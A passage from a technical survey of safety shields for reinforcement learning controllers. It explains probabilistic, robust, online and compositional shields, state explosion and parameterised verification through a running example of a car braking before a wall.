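**Over-blocking.** A shield with zero tolerance blocks every action that could lead to failure, however unlikely. Heck and colleagues note that this may be most of the actions. If the model allows the car's brakes to fail completely in any turn, the only safe states are the six in which the car stands still, and the shield never lets it move. Minimum interference doesn't prevent this. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that every blocked action would be dangerous in some environment that fits the model, but the real environment may be a different one.

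Over-blocking shows up in the log as a high share of blocked actions and little progress. It helps to record which possible outcome led to each block. If most blocks are due to the possibility of total brake failure and the brakes have never failed, the designer should investigate the assumption that they can fail completely. However, a thousand turns without a failure do not prove that the assumption can be dropped.

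**Dependence on the shield.** An agent that is not penalized for proposing unsafe actions may keep proposing them. The actions it executes look safe, but the share of proposals that the shield replaces stays high throughout training. A pre-shield leaves no rejected proposals to count, so the developer can instead record how much probability the network would give to the forbidden actions if they were available. Dependence on the shield does no harm while the shield works, but it becomes dangerous if someone runs the agent without the shield or if the shield's model is wrong.

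A fallback action can be unsafe in new conditions. On ice, for example, the car may brake at speed 2 and still be moving at speed 2 a turn later. The model has no such transition, so the guarantee no longer holds if even one appears in the log.

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues detects some of these cases. When it observes something that its model rules out, it enters a *paradise state*, which counts as a win for the controller because the controller only has to be safe in environments that fit the model. This does not invalidate the proof, but the shield then allows every action while the car is sliding. A designer should attach an alarm to that state and have the system take the most cautious action available.

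If a fallback controller rarely takes over, the logs contain little evidence of whether it still works. Regular trials can provide that evidence. For example, the controller can brake a vehicle on an empty road, and engineers can compare the stopping distance with the one in the model.

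## Bounding the probability of failure

A shield that tolerates no risk may keep the car parked forever because of a brake failure that happens once in a million turns. In other systems, no controller can rule out failure, because the system starts in a losing state or depends on parts that wear out. The designer can then give up the system or accept some risk and seek a weaker guarantee, a proof that the probability of ever entering a failure state is at most some limit $p$.

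### Adding probabilities to the model

A *Markov decision process* is an automaton whose outcomes have probabilities. $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and it does not depend on anything that happened before $s$. The outcome is now random, whereas in the earlier model an opponent chose it.

The *minimal failure probability* of a state, $V_{\min}(s)$, is the probability of ever reaching failure from $s$ under the policy that avoids it best. It is 1 in failure states, and elsewhere it is the smallest solution of

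$$V_{\min}(s) = \min_{a \in A(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\min}(s')$$

This is the earlier value iteration with a weighted average over outcomes instead of the maximum. In models with loops, the values may rise towards the answer without reaching it, so stopping early underestimates the risk. Pranger and Könighofer therefore made methods that account for this error the default in TempestPy.

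Suppose that braking takes 2 off the car's speed with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2. Braking is still the best action in all four losing states:

| State $(d,v)$ | Result of braking | Minimal failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| (0,2) | crash with probability 0.2, otherwise (0,0) | 0.2 |
| (1,3) | crash with probability 0.2, otherwise (0,1) | 0.2 |
| (2,3) | (0,2) with probability 0.2, otherwise (1,1) | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
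| (0,3) | crash either way | 1 |

The other 20 states keep a value of 0. A limit of 5 per cent readmits only $(2,3)$ and three actions that lead to it: accelerating at $(5,2)$, and accelerating or coasting at $(5,3)$.

The figure of 0.04 is correct only if the brakes' second response is independent of the first. If the first response is weak because the road is icy, the second will probably be weak too. If the probability of a second weak response is 0.9, the risk at $(2,3)$ is 0.18, which exceeds the 5 per cent limit. The designer would have to add the road's condition to the state. An absolute guarantee doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't use probabilities.

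Some uncertainty has no stable probabilities, such as the behaviour of another agent that is still learning. TempestPy also accepts models in which chance decides some outcomes and the other agents always act as harmfully as possible.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the risk that TempestPy calculates for action $a$ in state $s$, on the assumption that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a shield that compares this risk with that of the safest action. It allows $a$ if

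$$\delta \cdot Q(s,a) \le V_{\min}(s)$$

where the designer chooses $\delta$ between 0 and 1. At $\delta = 1$ only the safest actions pass, at 0.5 an action may be twice as risky as the safest one, and at 0 everything passes. In tests on the arcade game Pac-Man and on service robots, agents with such a shield needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes to learn.

The comparison gives odd results at both extremes. At $(5,2)$ the safest action has no risk, so the shield forbids accelerating for every $\delta$ above 0. At $(0,2)$ braking has a risk of 0.2 and accelerating is certain to cause a crash, but a shield with $\delta = 0.2$ allows both.

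TempestPy sets a fixed limit on $Q(s,a)$. If the limit is 5 per cent, no action passes at $(0,2)$, so the shield falls back to the least risky action. In such states, the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also allows actions whose risk is within a set margin of the lowest.

None of these rules limits the total risk. Heck and colleagues show this with an agent that passes through three stages and must keep its total probability of failure within 0.2. In each of the first two stages, it can take a safe action or one that fails with probability 0.1. The last stage has only one action, which also fails with probability 0.1.

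| First stage | Second stage | Total probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0.1 |
| risky | safe | 0.19 |
| safe | risky | 0.19 |
| risky | risky | 0.271 |

In both stages the risky action has a $Q$ of 0.19, so a shield with a fixed limit of 0.2 allows it twice. A shield that compares each action with the safest one at $\delta = 0.5$ also allows it twice. A correct shield has to track whether the agent has already taken a risk. The *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* paper acknowledges that its shield ignores past risk for the sake of tractability.

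The same thing happens to the car if someone puts it back at $(5,2)$ after every stop. Accelerating carries a crash risk of 0.04 each time, within the 5 per cent limit, but after 20 approaches the probability that the car has crashed is 0.56. A risk limit therefore means little unless the designer states the period it covers. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's examples, the limit is 5 per cent over the next 15 steps, and the shield applies it again at every step.

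### Why no shield is both safe and maximally permissive

When safety must be absolute, the table of allowed actions is safe and never interferes with an agent that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit on the probability of failure strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can do both.

The proof uses a fair coin toss to send the agent left or right. On each side, the agent can take a harmless action or one that certainly causes failure. The probability of failure must not exceed 0.5. An agent that takes the fatal action on only one side, whether left or right, fails half the time, which is within the limit, but an agent that takes it on both sides always fails.

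A safe shield must stop this last agent on at least one side, say the left. Once the coin has sent the agent left, nothing in the run so far distinguishes it from the agent that is fatal only on the left, so the shield must stop that agent too, even though that agent meets the limit. The same argument applies on the right. Adding a random step before the toss extends the proof to the other limits.

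It is difficult for a shield to enforce a limit on the probability of failure because that probability depends on every branch the run could have taken, and the shield observes only one. With a limit of zero this doesn't matter, since a fatal action on one branch breaks the limit whatever the agent would have done on the others.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield therefore has to assume something about the branches it cannot observe. Heck and colleagues' *optimistic shield* assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible on all of them. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken. If $s_k$ and $a_k$ are the state and action at step $k$, and $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the run up to that point, the total after step $t$ is

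$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q(s_k,a_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big)$$

The shield allows an action as long as the total stays within $p - V_{\min}(s_0)$. In the three-stage journey, this limit is 0.1. The risky action adds 0.09 in the first stage. In the second, it would add another 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and push the total over the limit, so the shield blocks it. If the agent picks its actions at random, the formula uses the average of $Q$ over its choices, and the shield needs the agent's probabilities as well as the action it drew.

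The *pessimistic shield* assumes the most dangerous behaviour on every other branch, so the agent may take a risky action only after safe actions have brought the worst-case probability of failure within the limit. The worst policy for the journey fails with probability 0.271, which is 0.071 over the limit. Taking the safe action in the first stage lowers this probability by 0.081, so the agent may then take the risky action in the second.

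Both shields work on the journey, but the coin separates them:

| Shield | Where it allows the fatal action | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | on both sides | 1 |
| Pessimistic | on neither side | 0 |
| Saturated | on one side, for example | 0.5 |

The optimistic shield never interferes with an agent that meets the limit, but it guarantees only that each run, taken alone, could have come from a safe agent. The pessimistic shield guarantees the limit, but it may block agents that would have kept to it.

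A *saturated* shield is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any additional policy. In the coin example, one such shield allows the fatal action only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. Others allow it with probability up to $q$ on the left and up to $1-q$ on the right, for any $q$ between 0 and 1. None is more permissive than the rest, so the designer has to decide where freedom is most useful.

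Saturated shields always exist, but Heck and colleagues have no general algorithm for computing one. They approximate it from a log of the agent's behaviour:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take a choice from the log, together with the run that led up to it.
3. Compute the highest failure probability any agent could reach if the shield allowed that choice as well.
4. Add the choice if this probability is within the limit, and otherwise leave it out.
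5. Go on to the next choice.

The order matters, because a useless choice early in the log can use up risk that a later one needed. The log can come from earlier runs, or the shield can grow after each episode as the agent works. Updating the shield mid-episode would be unsafe. In the coin game, it would allow the fatal action on whichever side the coin toss had selected, and the agent would always fail.

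### Tests on four small models

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery tasks, the largest with about 87,000 states. Each cell below gives the probability of failure and the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed, for an agent that pursues reward and ignores safety. The threshold shield in the table is additive, so it uses the difference from the safest action instead of the ratio.

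| Task | Limit | Absolute shield | Threshold shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 0.01 | 0, 77% | 0.479, about 100% | 0.010, 79% |
| Power management | 0.05 | 0, 77% | 0.479, about 100% | 0.050, 85% |
| Power management | 0.2 | 0, 77% | 0.479, about 100% | 0.097, 91% |
| Larger drone task | 0.01 | 0, 16% | 0, 16% | 0, 16% |
| Larger drone task | 0.05 | 0, 16% | 0, 16% | 0.050, 26% |
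| Larger drone task | 0.2 | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.200, 74% |

The threshold shield mostly behaved either like an absolute shield or like no shield. In the last row it did better than the shield built from a log, but it was not guaranteed to stay under the limit. The optimistic shield was worse. With a limit of 1 per cent, an agent acting at random on the larger drone task still failed in about 78 per cent of simulated runs. The pessimistic shield allowed almost nothing that the absolute shield blocked.

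The shields built from logs used a million steps of data, though about 40,000 steps gave nearly the same result on most tasks. They processed at least 700 queries per second. Growing the shield during operation allowed only slightly less freedom than building it in advance.

In all four tasks, some policy avoids failure entirely. The results therefore show how much freedom an agent gains when it is allowed a small risk, but they don't cover systems in which some risk is unavoidable, which most need a limit on the probability of failure. The original ratio test did no better than an absolute shield in these tasks because it never allows a risky action where a riskless one exists.

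### Declaring a budget before the outcome

A shield can get around the coin problem if the agent reveals more about its plans. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds safety information to the state and constrains the agent's actions in this larger model. In the version by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the added information is a *violation budget*, the probability of failure that the agent may still incur. It starts at $p$. Along with each action $a$, the agent assigns a budget $v(s')$ to every possible next state. If the current budget is $y$, the shield requires

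$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \le y \qquad \text{and} \qquad v(s') \ge V_{\min}(s') \text{ for every } s'$$

The budget is always 1 in a failure state, and its expected value never rises, so the probability of reaching failure cannot exceed the initial budget.

In the coin game, an agent that wants to take the fatal action on the left declares a budget of 1 for the left and 0 for the right before the toss. An agent that wants to take it on the right declares the reverse. Either agent can carry out its plan, but no agent can take the fatal action on both sides. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which covers shields that receive only the run so far and the agent's current choice.

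Budgets also limit the risk from repeated approaches. If the car brakes at $(2,3)$ with a budget of 0.05, the outcome $(0,2)$ has a probability of 0.2 and needs a budget of at least 0.2, which uses 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the total. The remaining 0.01 allows a budget of at most 0.01 / 0.8 = 0.0125 for the outcome $(1,1)$, which has a probability of 0.8. If someone then returns the car to $(5,2)$, this budget is too small for a second approach at full speed, and the shield allows only actions with no risk or almost none from then on.

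### When nobody knows the probabilities

The 0.2 probability of weak braking must be estimated from tests. Suppose engineers test the brakes 100 times and get 20 weak responses. The Clopper-Pearson method, a standard choice, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.29 for the true probability. At the upper end, the risk at $(2,3)$ is about 0.085, so the state fails the 5 per cent limit that it passed with the estimate of 0.2. With 400 weak responses in 2,000 tests, the upper end is about 0.218 and the risk is about 0.048, so the state passes.

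"With 95 per cent confidence" describes the method of collecting data, not the share of the car's runs that are safe. If the engineers repeated the whole series of tests many times, at least 95 per cent of the resulting intervals would contain the true probability of failure. The limit holds if the interval is right, but otherwise the risk could be anything, and every car built on the same data has the same error. The overall probability of failure must therefore include both the chance that the tests give a wrong interval and the chance that the car fails on the drive that follows. A 5 per cent limit with 95 per cent confidence guarantees that this probability is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or just under 10 per cent.

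A larger model needs a stricter interval for each transition, because one wrong interval can invalidate the shield. For 95 per cent confidence in a model with 1,000 uncertain transitions, the simplest method allows each interval an error probability of only 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. The intervals also remain valid only if the transition probabilities stay the same after the tests, and brake wear would change them.

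Even after 2,000 tests without a complete brake failure, the probability of one could still be nearly 0.2 per cent. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe two ways to rule out such a failure. The designer can state in advance which transitions exist, or assume that every existing transition has at least some minimum probability $p_{\min}$. Under the second approach, enough samples will rule out a missed transition with the chosen confidence. But the samples cannot confirm $p_{\min}$, so the guarantee would not cover a failure whose probability is below it.

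### Robust shields

A *robust* Markov decision process has a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible distributions over outcomes for each state and action, for example all those that fit the intervals. An imaginary adversary picks the distribution from this set. The minimal failure probability becomes

$$\beta(s) = \min_{a \in A(s)} \; \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \; \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, \beta(s')$$

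for states that are not failures. The adversary from the safety game is back, but it chooses only among the probabilities that the data leave open. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield applies the budget rule to the worst distribution in the set, with $\beta$ in place of $V_{\min}$.

Every agent that obeys the shield provably stays within the limit, provided that the true probabilities lie in the sets. Under some technical conditions, for any policy that is safe under all the distributions in the sets, the shield also permits one that earns nearly as much reward. Under these conditions, the loss in reward compared with the best safe policy in the real system shrinks as the data improve.

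The experiments compared the robust shield with one that treats the estimated probabilities as exact, using two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man. With few to moderate samples, the shield that treats estimates as exact often earned high rewards but broke the safety limit. The robust shield stayed within the limit and earned less at first, but its rewards came close to those of a shield that uses the true probabilities as the number of samples increased. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples produced intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

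The safety measurements add little to the proof. Each evaluation consisted of 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, and an agent that fails in 10 per cent of episodes will complete 15 without failing about one time in five. Four of the six tests also allowed failure in half of all runs. The comparison with the other shield is more informative, because its violations were frequent enough to appear even in these tests.

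The robust shield needs a lot of data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took between 10 and 20,000 samples for every combination of state and action. For Pac-Man, they reduced the model to the positions and directions of Pac-Man and the ghost, leaving out the coins, which have up to 2^28 configurations. The reduced model has 4,624 states, so taking 20,000 samples in each state requires more than 90 million samples per action.

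*ProSh* (2025) uses learned estimates of future cost instead of a model, so its budget rules hold only approximately. Another way to save data is to assume that braking works the same way in every state, as in the brake tests above, so that one series of tests serves the whole model. The guarantee then also depends on that assumption.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could sample every state because they had a simulator. To measure what happens at $(2,3)$ with a real car, engineers would have to drive it at the wall at full speed thousands of times. If they use a simulator instead, the confidence level applies only to the simulator's probabilities, which still have to be compared with the real car's.

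## Handling state spaces too large to enumerate

Most of the methods so far begin by listing states. One car in front of a wall has 24 non-failure states. Ten such cars, each in its own lane, have 24^10 joint states, or about 6.3 × 10^13. The controller has 3^10 = 59,049 joint actions, and when all ten cars brake, there can be 2^10 = 1,024 outcomes. Storing one bit per joint state to record whether it is safe would take about 8 terabytes. Researchers call this growth *state explosion*.

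Because these cars never interact, an engineer can compute the table for one car and copy it ten times. This stops working as soon as two cars share a lane. The next section covers ways to divide such a problem among the agents. The remedies below apply to the joint problem as a whole and are listed roughly in the order an engineer would try them.

### Describing sets instead of listing states

A short formula can describe a huge set. The condition $d \ge v(v-1)/2$ describes the 20 safe states of one car, and ten copies of it joined by "and" describe all 20^10, or about 10^13, safe joint states.

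A *binary decision diagram* stores such descriptions as a flow chart that tests one bit of the state at a time and ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". It stores identical parts only once. One car takes five bits, three for the distance and two for the speed, so its chart has at most 31 tests. The chart for ten cars can consist of ten such charts in a row, with at most 310 tests. The deletion algorithm for the safe region can work directly on these charts and delete millions of states in one operation. The guarantee is unaffected because the chart describes exactly the same set as a list of the states would.

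The charts stay small only if the variables interact in a simple way and the tests come in a good order. Suppose the ten cars form five pairs, and the two cars in a pair must always have the same speed. A chart is small if it tests each car right after its partner, but if it first tests one car from each pair, it must distinguish 4^5 = 1,024 combinations of speeds before it tests any of their partners.

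Jensen (2003), in *Efficient BDD-Based Planning for Non-Deterministic, Fault-Tolerant, and Adversarial Domains*, reported that binary decision diagrams (BDDs) often grew rapidly as a search progressed. He combined them with heuristics that guide the search towards the goal, and this combination often outperformed both ordinary heuristic search and unguided BDD search. He also wrote algorithms that plan for a limited number of faults instead of every combination of faults, so the resulting plans carry no guarantee if more faults occur than that limit.

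State-space blow-up is still a problem. In their 2026 experiments, Schmalz and Jain could describe the failure states compactly with a decision diagram, but after only a few steps of working backwards from those states, the diagrams no longer fitted into memory.

A *satisfiability solver* finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist, without building the set. To verify a car that always brakes, an engineer can use the solver to look for a state that satisfies the condition $d \ge v(v-1)/2$ and from which braking may lead to a crash or to a state that violates the condition. If there is no such state, the car is safe from every state that satisfies the condition. However, somebody has to guess the condition first. The engineer can also search for a crash within, say, 20 steps without guessing a condition, but finding none does not rule out a crash at step 21.

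### Merging states

If the exact set is too complicated to describe, the designer can make the model coarser by treating several states as one. For example, the model of the car could record the exact speed but only whether the wall is near (0 to 2 cells) or far (3 to 5 cells), which leaves eight merged states.

Merging states is sound if each merged state allows every outcome that any of its members allows. The merged model then over-approximates the original, so a controller that is safe in the merged model is also safe in the original, provided each action it chooses is available in every member of the merged state. For example, a car near the wall at speed 1 must not coast, because it may already be touching the wall.

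An unsound merge gives the whole group the outcomes of one typical member. Suppose the designer computes the outcomes for "near" from the middle distance, 1. Coasting at speed 1 takes the car from distance 1 to distance 0, which is also "near", so in this model the car can coast towards the wall forever without reaching it. A real car coasting from two cells away crashes on the third turn.

Soundness has a price, which depends on what the model distinguishes:

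| What the model distinguishes | States in the model | Original states it proves safe |
|---|---|---|
| every distance and speed | 24 | 20 |
| distances 0–2 and 3–5, every speed | 8 | 15 |
| distances 0, 1–2 and 3–5, every speed | 12 | 20 |
| every distance, no speed | 6 | 0 |

The safe region in the last row is empty only because of the abstraction. The model omits speed, so a braking car can move up to two cells every turn, however long it has been braking, and can eventually hit the wall from any distance. An engineer who sees only the empty result cannot tell whether the problem is unsolvable or the model is too coarse.

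### Refining a merge that is too coarse

*Counterexample-guided refinement* settles the question by testing the environment's winning strategy:

1. Compute the safe region of the merged model.
2. If it contains the starting state, stop. The controller also works in the original model.
3. Otherwise, take the environment's winning strategy and replay it in the original model.
4. If the strategy wins there too, no controller can guarantee safety, and the designer has to change the problem.
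5. If the replay breaks down, split the merged state where it does so, and return to step 1.

In the eight-state model, a car that starts at $(2,2)$ is in the state "near, speed 2", which is losing because weak braking may cause a crash. In the original model, weak braking takes the car from $(2,2)$ to $(1,1)$ without a crash. A failure like this, which exists only in the merged model, is called a *spurious counterexample*. The crash was possible only for a car at distance 0, so the algorithm splits "near" into 0 and 1–2. The resulting 12-state model in the table recovers the whole safe region. Its three distance groups match the three rows of the car's table of allowed actions, so it keeps all the information a shield needs.

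In a finite model, the loop always ends, though in the worst case it undoes every merge first. With continuous states, which a later section covers, it may never end. Even with merging, the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten cars with 12 states each after merging still have about 6.2 × 10^10 joint states.

### Searching from the current state only

Before acting, a controller must determine whether a few particular states are safe, which it may be able to do without computing the whole safe region. If all ten cars are stationary and five cells from their walls, the plan "everybody coasts" leaves the joint state unchanged, so checking that one state proves that the plan is safe forever.

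Schmalz and Jain compare three algorithms for deciding whether a single state is safe. One works backwards from failure, like the linear-time method described earlier. *TarjanSafe*, from earlier work by Jain and others, searches forwards from that state and looks for cycles that avoid failure. The third, *iPI*, is new. It starts with a plan, tries to prove it safe, marks the states that turn out to be unsafe, and changes the plan only where it has to.

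| Algorithm | Best case, if a safe plan exists | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards from failure | proportional to the number of failure states | proportional to the number of transitions |
| TarjanSafe | proportional to the size of the smallest safe plan | exponential in the number of states |
| iPI | proportional to the size of the smallest safe plan | proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions |

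For one car at $(5,0)$, suppose iPI tries accelerating first, then coasting, then braking. It follows the car to $(4,1)$ and then $(2,2)$. At $(2,2)$, accelerating means a crash, and coasting leads to $(0,2)$, where every action can end in a crash. iPI therefore marks $(0,2)$ as unsafe and switches to braking at $(2,2)$. The search produces the same seven-row reaction plan as before and examines eight of the 24 states.

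TarjanSafe's weakness is that it can explore the same state many times. Schmalz and Jain construct a model with two states in each layer, in which every action may lead to either state in the next layer. With 30 layers, the model has only 62 states, but TarjanSafe follows about a billion paths through them.

In their experiments, iPI decided almost every case within one second. The largest problems had 80 integer variables with a bound of 70, which allows more than 10^147 combinations of values. This speed was possible because safe states often had a short cycle that avoided failure, like that of the parked cars, and because a shallow search from unsafe states was enough to show that failure was unavoidable. TarjanSafe did as well as iPI on most of the problems but was exponentially slower on one based on the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird must fly around an obstacle course forever. The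 experiments therefore provide little evidence about systems whose only safe plans are long and intricate.

The work is meant to test learned policies before deployment by finding actions that lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. A runtime filter could run the same search on every state that a proposed action may lead to, but some searches would take too long. The experiments had a 15-minute limit, and a search that times out doesn't establish whether the state is safe. The filter still keeps its guarantee if it treats such states as unsafe and already has a proven plan for the current state to fall back on.

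### Computing a shield while the agent runs

An *online shield* makes the search smaller by looking only a fixed number of steps ahead. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) proposed the idea, and Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, developed it further. Their example is a service robot that drives along corridors and makes decisions only at corners and crossings. While it drives down a corridor, the shield prepares for the next crossing:

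1. It works out where the other agents could be by the time the robot arrives.
2. For each corridor the robot could take next, it builds a small probabilistic model of the following steps.
3. It computes the lowest probability of a collision within those steps.
4. It blocks the corridors that are too risky compared with the safest one.

If another agent makes a decision in the meantime, the shield can update its results. A corridor with a collision probability of zero needs no update, because it is safe whatever the other agents do.

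The method works because decisions are rare and the robot has time to compute between them. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no upper bound on computing time, so the robot must be able to wait at a crossing. They also note that with many agents or frequent decisions, even the small models grow too large, and that the shield guarantees nothing beyond its horizon.

In the car example, a horizon that is too short can allow an unsafe action. From $(5,3)$, a shield that looks two moves ahead lets the car coast to the losing state $(2,3)$, because no crash can happen within two moves. Looking three moves ahead prevents this, and here it also gives the exact table of allowed actions, since no losing state is more than two forced moves from failure. For a large system, nobody knows in advance how long the horizon must be. A safer design requires every look-ahead to end in a state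 from which a fallback controller is known to be safe, as in the Simplex architecture.

Könighofer and colleagues tested the shield on a two-player version of the game Snake. Shielded agents performed better during training. In most experiments, however, agents trained with the shield behaved less safely once it was removed than agents trained without one, even when training included a penalty for every blocked action. This supports Alshiekh and colleagues' advice to leave a shield on after training.

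### One controller for many systems

A robot that moves to a new building needs a new model, and its controller normally has to be synthesized again. Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Universal Safety Controllers*, do the computationally demanding part only once, by deriving a *universal controller* from the specification alone, without a model of the *plant* (the system under control). Each output of the controller comes with a *prophecy*, a condition on the plant's future behaviour under which that output is safe. Given a plant model, their tool UNICON checks the prophecies against it and keeps the outputs whose conditions hold.

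For example, a scheduler might have to assign every task to one of two processors without ever choosing a busy one. Alternating between them works if each processor is busy for exactly one step per task, but fails if the processors are slower. The universal controller instead has a rule of the form "assign the task to processor 1 if this causes no overload now and leaves a safe way to continue".

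For safety specifications, UNICON finds a correct controller whenever one exists. Its running time grows linearly with the size of the plant but doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. In tests with a robot that had to avoid walls and a second robot, it scaled well to larger grids, while the standard method soon became impractically slow. It helped that the rules were short, the prophecies did not grow with the grid, and UNICON could often check them without exploring the whole plant. On 68 problems from SYNTCOMP, the annual competition for synthesis tools, it was about as fast as the standard method, because the plants were small and left little room for a speedup.

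Exact prophecies are hard to compute and to read. A follow-up paper, *Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies* (Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues, 2025), presents UCLearn, a tool that learns simpler ones from example plants. For the scheduler, the learned prophecy is "processor 1 is not busy". After learning from a single two-by-two grid, UCLearn was more than ten times faster than both UNICON and the standard method on larger grids. On a competition problem about granting or cancelling requests within three steps, it was up to eight times faster than the standard method.

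A learned prophecy can be wrong about a new plant. The condition "not busy", for example, fails on processors that report being busy only once they are overloaded. UCLearn therefore verifies every finished controller against its plant, and if the check fails, it adds that plant to its examples and learns again. The guarantee comes from this check and doesn't depend on how good the learning was. However, as Finkbeiner and colleagues note, UCLearn is faster only when the learned prophecies suit the new plant. Even a check that runs in time linear in the size of the plant would take far too long on one with 6.3 × 10^13 states, unless it can stop early.

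### Proving a property for any number of agents

When the number of agents is not fixed, *parameterised verification* aims to prove a property for every number of identical agents at once. The most convenient tool is a *cutoff*, a number $k$ such that if the property holds for $k$ agents, it also holds for any larger number. The engineer then only has to check the system with $k$ agents and any smaller sizes in use.

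For example, suppose identical agents in a ring pass round a token that lets its holder edit a shared file, and an engineer wants to prove that no two agents ever edit at the same time. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi proved in *Reasoning about Rings* (1995) that the cutoff is four for properties of any two agents in such a ring. With four agents, two can be neighbours or have another agent between them on both sides, and adding more agents creates no new situation that affects whether such a property holds. The theorem requires that the token carries no information and that the property doesn't count individual steps.

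Testing a few small cases cannot replace such a theorem, because a property that holds in those cases may fail in a larger system. For example, "of any two agents, one holds the token" is true in a ring of two agents but false in a ring of three.

No general method for finding cutoffs can exist. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in *Limits for Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems* (1986) that no algorithm can decide, for every family of finite systems with one member for each number $n$, whether all members satisfy a given property. In their proof, member $n$ simulates the first $n$ steps of an arbitrary computer program and enters a failure state if the program halts. All members are then safe exactly when the program never halts, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for all programs. Ichiro Suzuki extended the result in 1988 to identical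 agents in a ring, which can together simulate a computer by passing information to one another.

Cutoffs therefore exist only for restricted kinds of communication, and learned agents make even those hard to use. Although ten copies of one policy may count as identical, ten separately trained policies do not. The engineer can still model all ten with one over-approximation that includes everything any of them might do, and apply the cutoff to that model. But if one policy may edit without the token, the model has to allow all ten to do so, and the proof fails.

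## Dividing a guarantee among agents with partial views

The filters so far look up the exact state of the system, which many sensors cannot supply. Suppose the car in front of the wall measures its speed exactly but its distance only as "0 or 1", "2 or 3" or "4 or 5" cells. At speed 2 with a reading of "2 or 3", the car is at either $(2,2)$ or $(3,2)$. Coasting is safe at $(3,2)$, but from $(2,2)$ it leads to the losing state $(0,2)$, so the controller must not coast. Braking is the only action that is safe in both states.

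### Tracking the possible states

A controller with a coarse sensor can keep a set $B$ of all the states that fit what it has observed and done so far. After it takes action $a$ and receives the reading $z$, the new set is

$$B' = \{\, s' : s' \in T(s,a) \text{ for some } s \in B, \text{ and } s' \text{ can produce the reading } z \,\}$$

The update requires a list of possible transitions but not their probabilities. If the car brakes when $B$ is $\{(2,2),(3,2)\}$, it ends up at $(1,1)$, $(2,0)$, $(2,1)$ or $(3,0)$. If the sensor then reports speed 1 and a distance of "0 or 1", only $(1,1)$ fits, so the car may coast. A controller without memory would also have to allow for $(0,1)$, where only braking is safe.

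If the controller allows only actions that are safe in every state of $B$, the car can always brake. In other systems, this rule can leave no allowed action, for example when one possible state requires a swerve to the left and another requires a swerve to the right. The controller has to avoid such sets, just as it avoids losing states. An algorithm can find them by solving the safety game on sets of states instead of single states, with the same deletion rule.

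The difficulty is the number of sets. The car's 24 non-failure states form 2^24 − 1, or 16,777,215, non-empty sets. This sensor never leaves more than two states possible, so only 36 of the sets can occur, but a poorer sensor would not limit them this way. The general problem is complete for exponential time, so no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reduces the number of sets by dividing the model into parts. In one test, an agent must cross a grid with traps. It does not know where it started, each move may take it one cell or two, and it observes only whether it is on an ordinary cell, in a trap or at the exit. Carr and colleagues divide the grid into quadrants and compute a shield for each. Each quadrant's model also includes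 the cells just outside the quadrant that the agent can reach in one move, and treats them as endpoints. As the agent moves, each quadrant's model tracks the possible states it contains, and the agent may take only actions that all the quadrants' shields allow.

On a 20-by-20 grid, a model with just 401 states, computing a single shield for the whole grid had not finished after 100,000 seconds (more than a day), while computing the shields for the quadrants took 27 minutes. Averaged over the learning tests, unshielded agents broke the safety rule 3,153 times during training and 1,023 times afterwards, while agents with either kind of shield never broke it. Carr and colleagues also claim that their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones, but this is hard to confirm from their published state counts. The largest model they solved whole has 10,368 states,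 and the largest they solved in parts, among those whose full size they give, has 49,235.

Their proof establishes that no permitted action leads into a trap, but not that some action is always permitted. For example, a designer might split the car's model into a far part (3 to 5 cells) and a near part (0 to 2 cells), and treat any non-failure state across the border as an acceptable endpoint for the far part. The far part's shield then permits the car to accelerate from $(3,2)$ to $(0,3)$, where the near part's shield permits no action. To prevent this, the designer has to check that each part's endpoints lie in the safe region of the next part.

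### Two agents and one unsafe combination

With several agents, each one is also uncertain about what the others are doing at the same moment. Adalat and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that each choose 0 or 1 simultaneously. Only the joint action $(1,1)$ is unsafe, and $(1,0)$ gives the team its highest reward. The agents could be two robots at a doorway wide enough for one, where 1 means going through and 0 means waiting.

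An agent that filters its own actions without knowing the other's choice must be prepared for either. Since 1 is unsafe if the other agent also chooses 1, both filters permit only 0, and neither robot ever goes through the doorway. A promise by one agent changes this:

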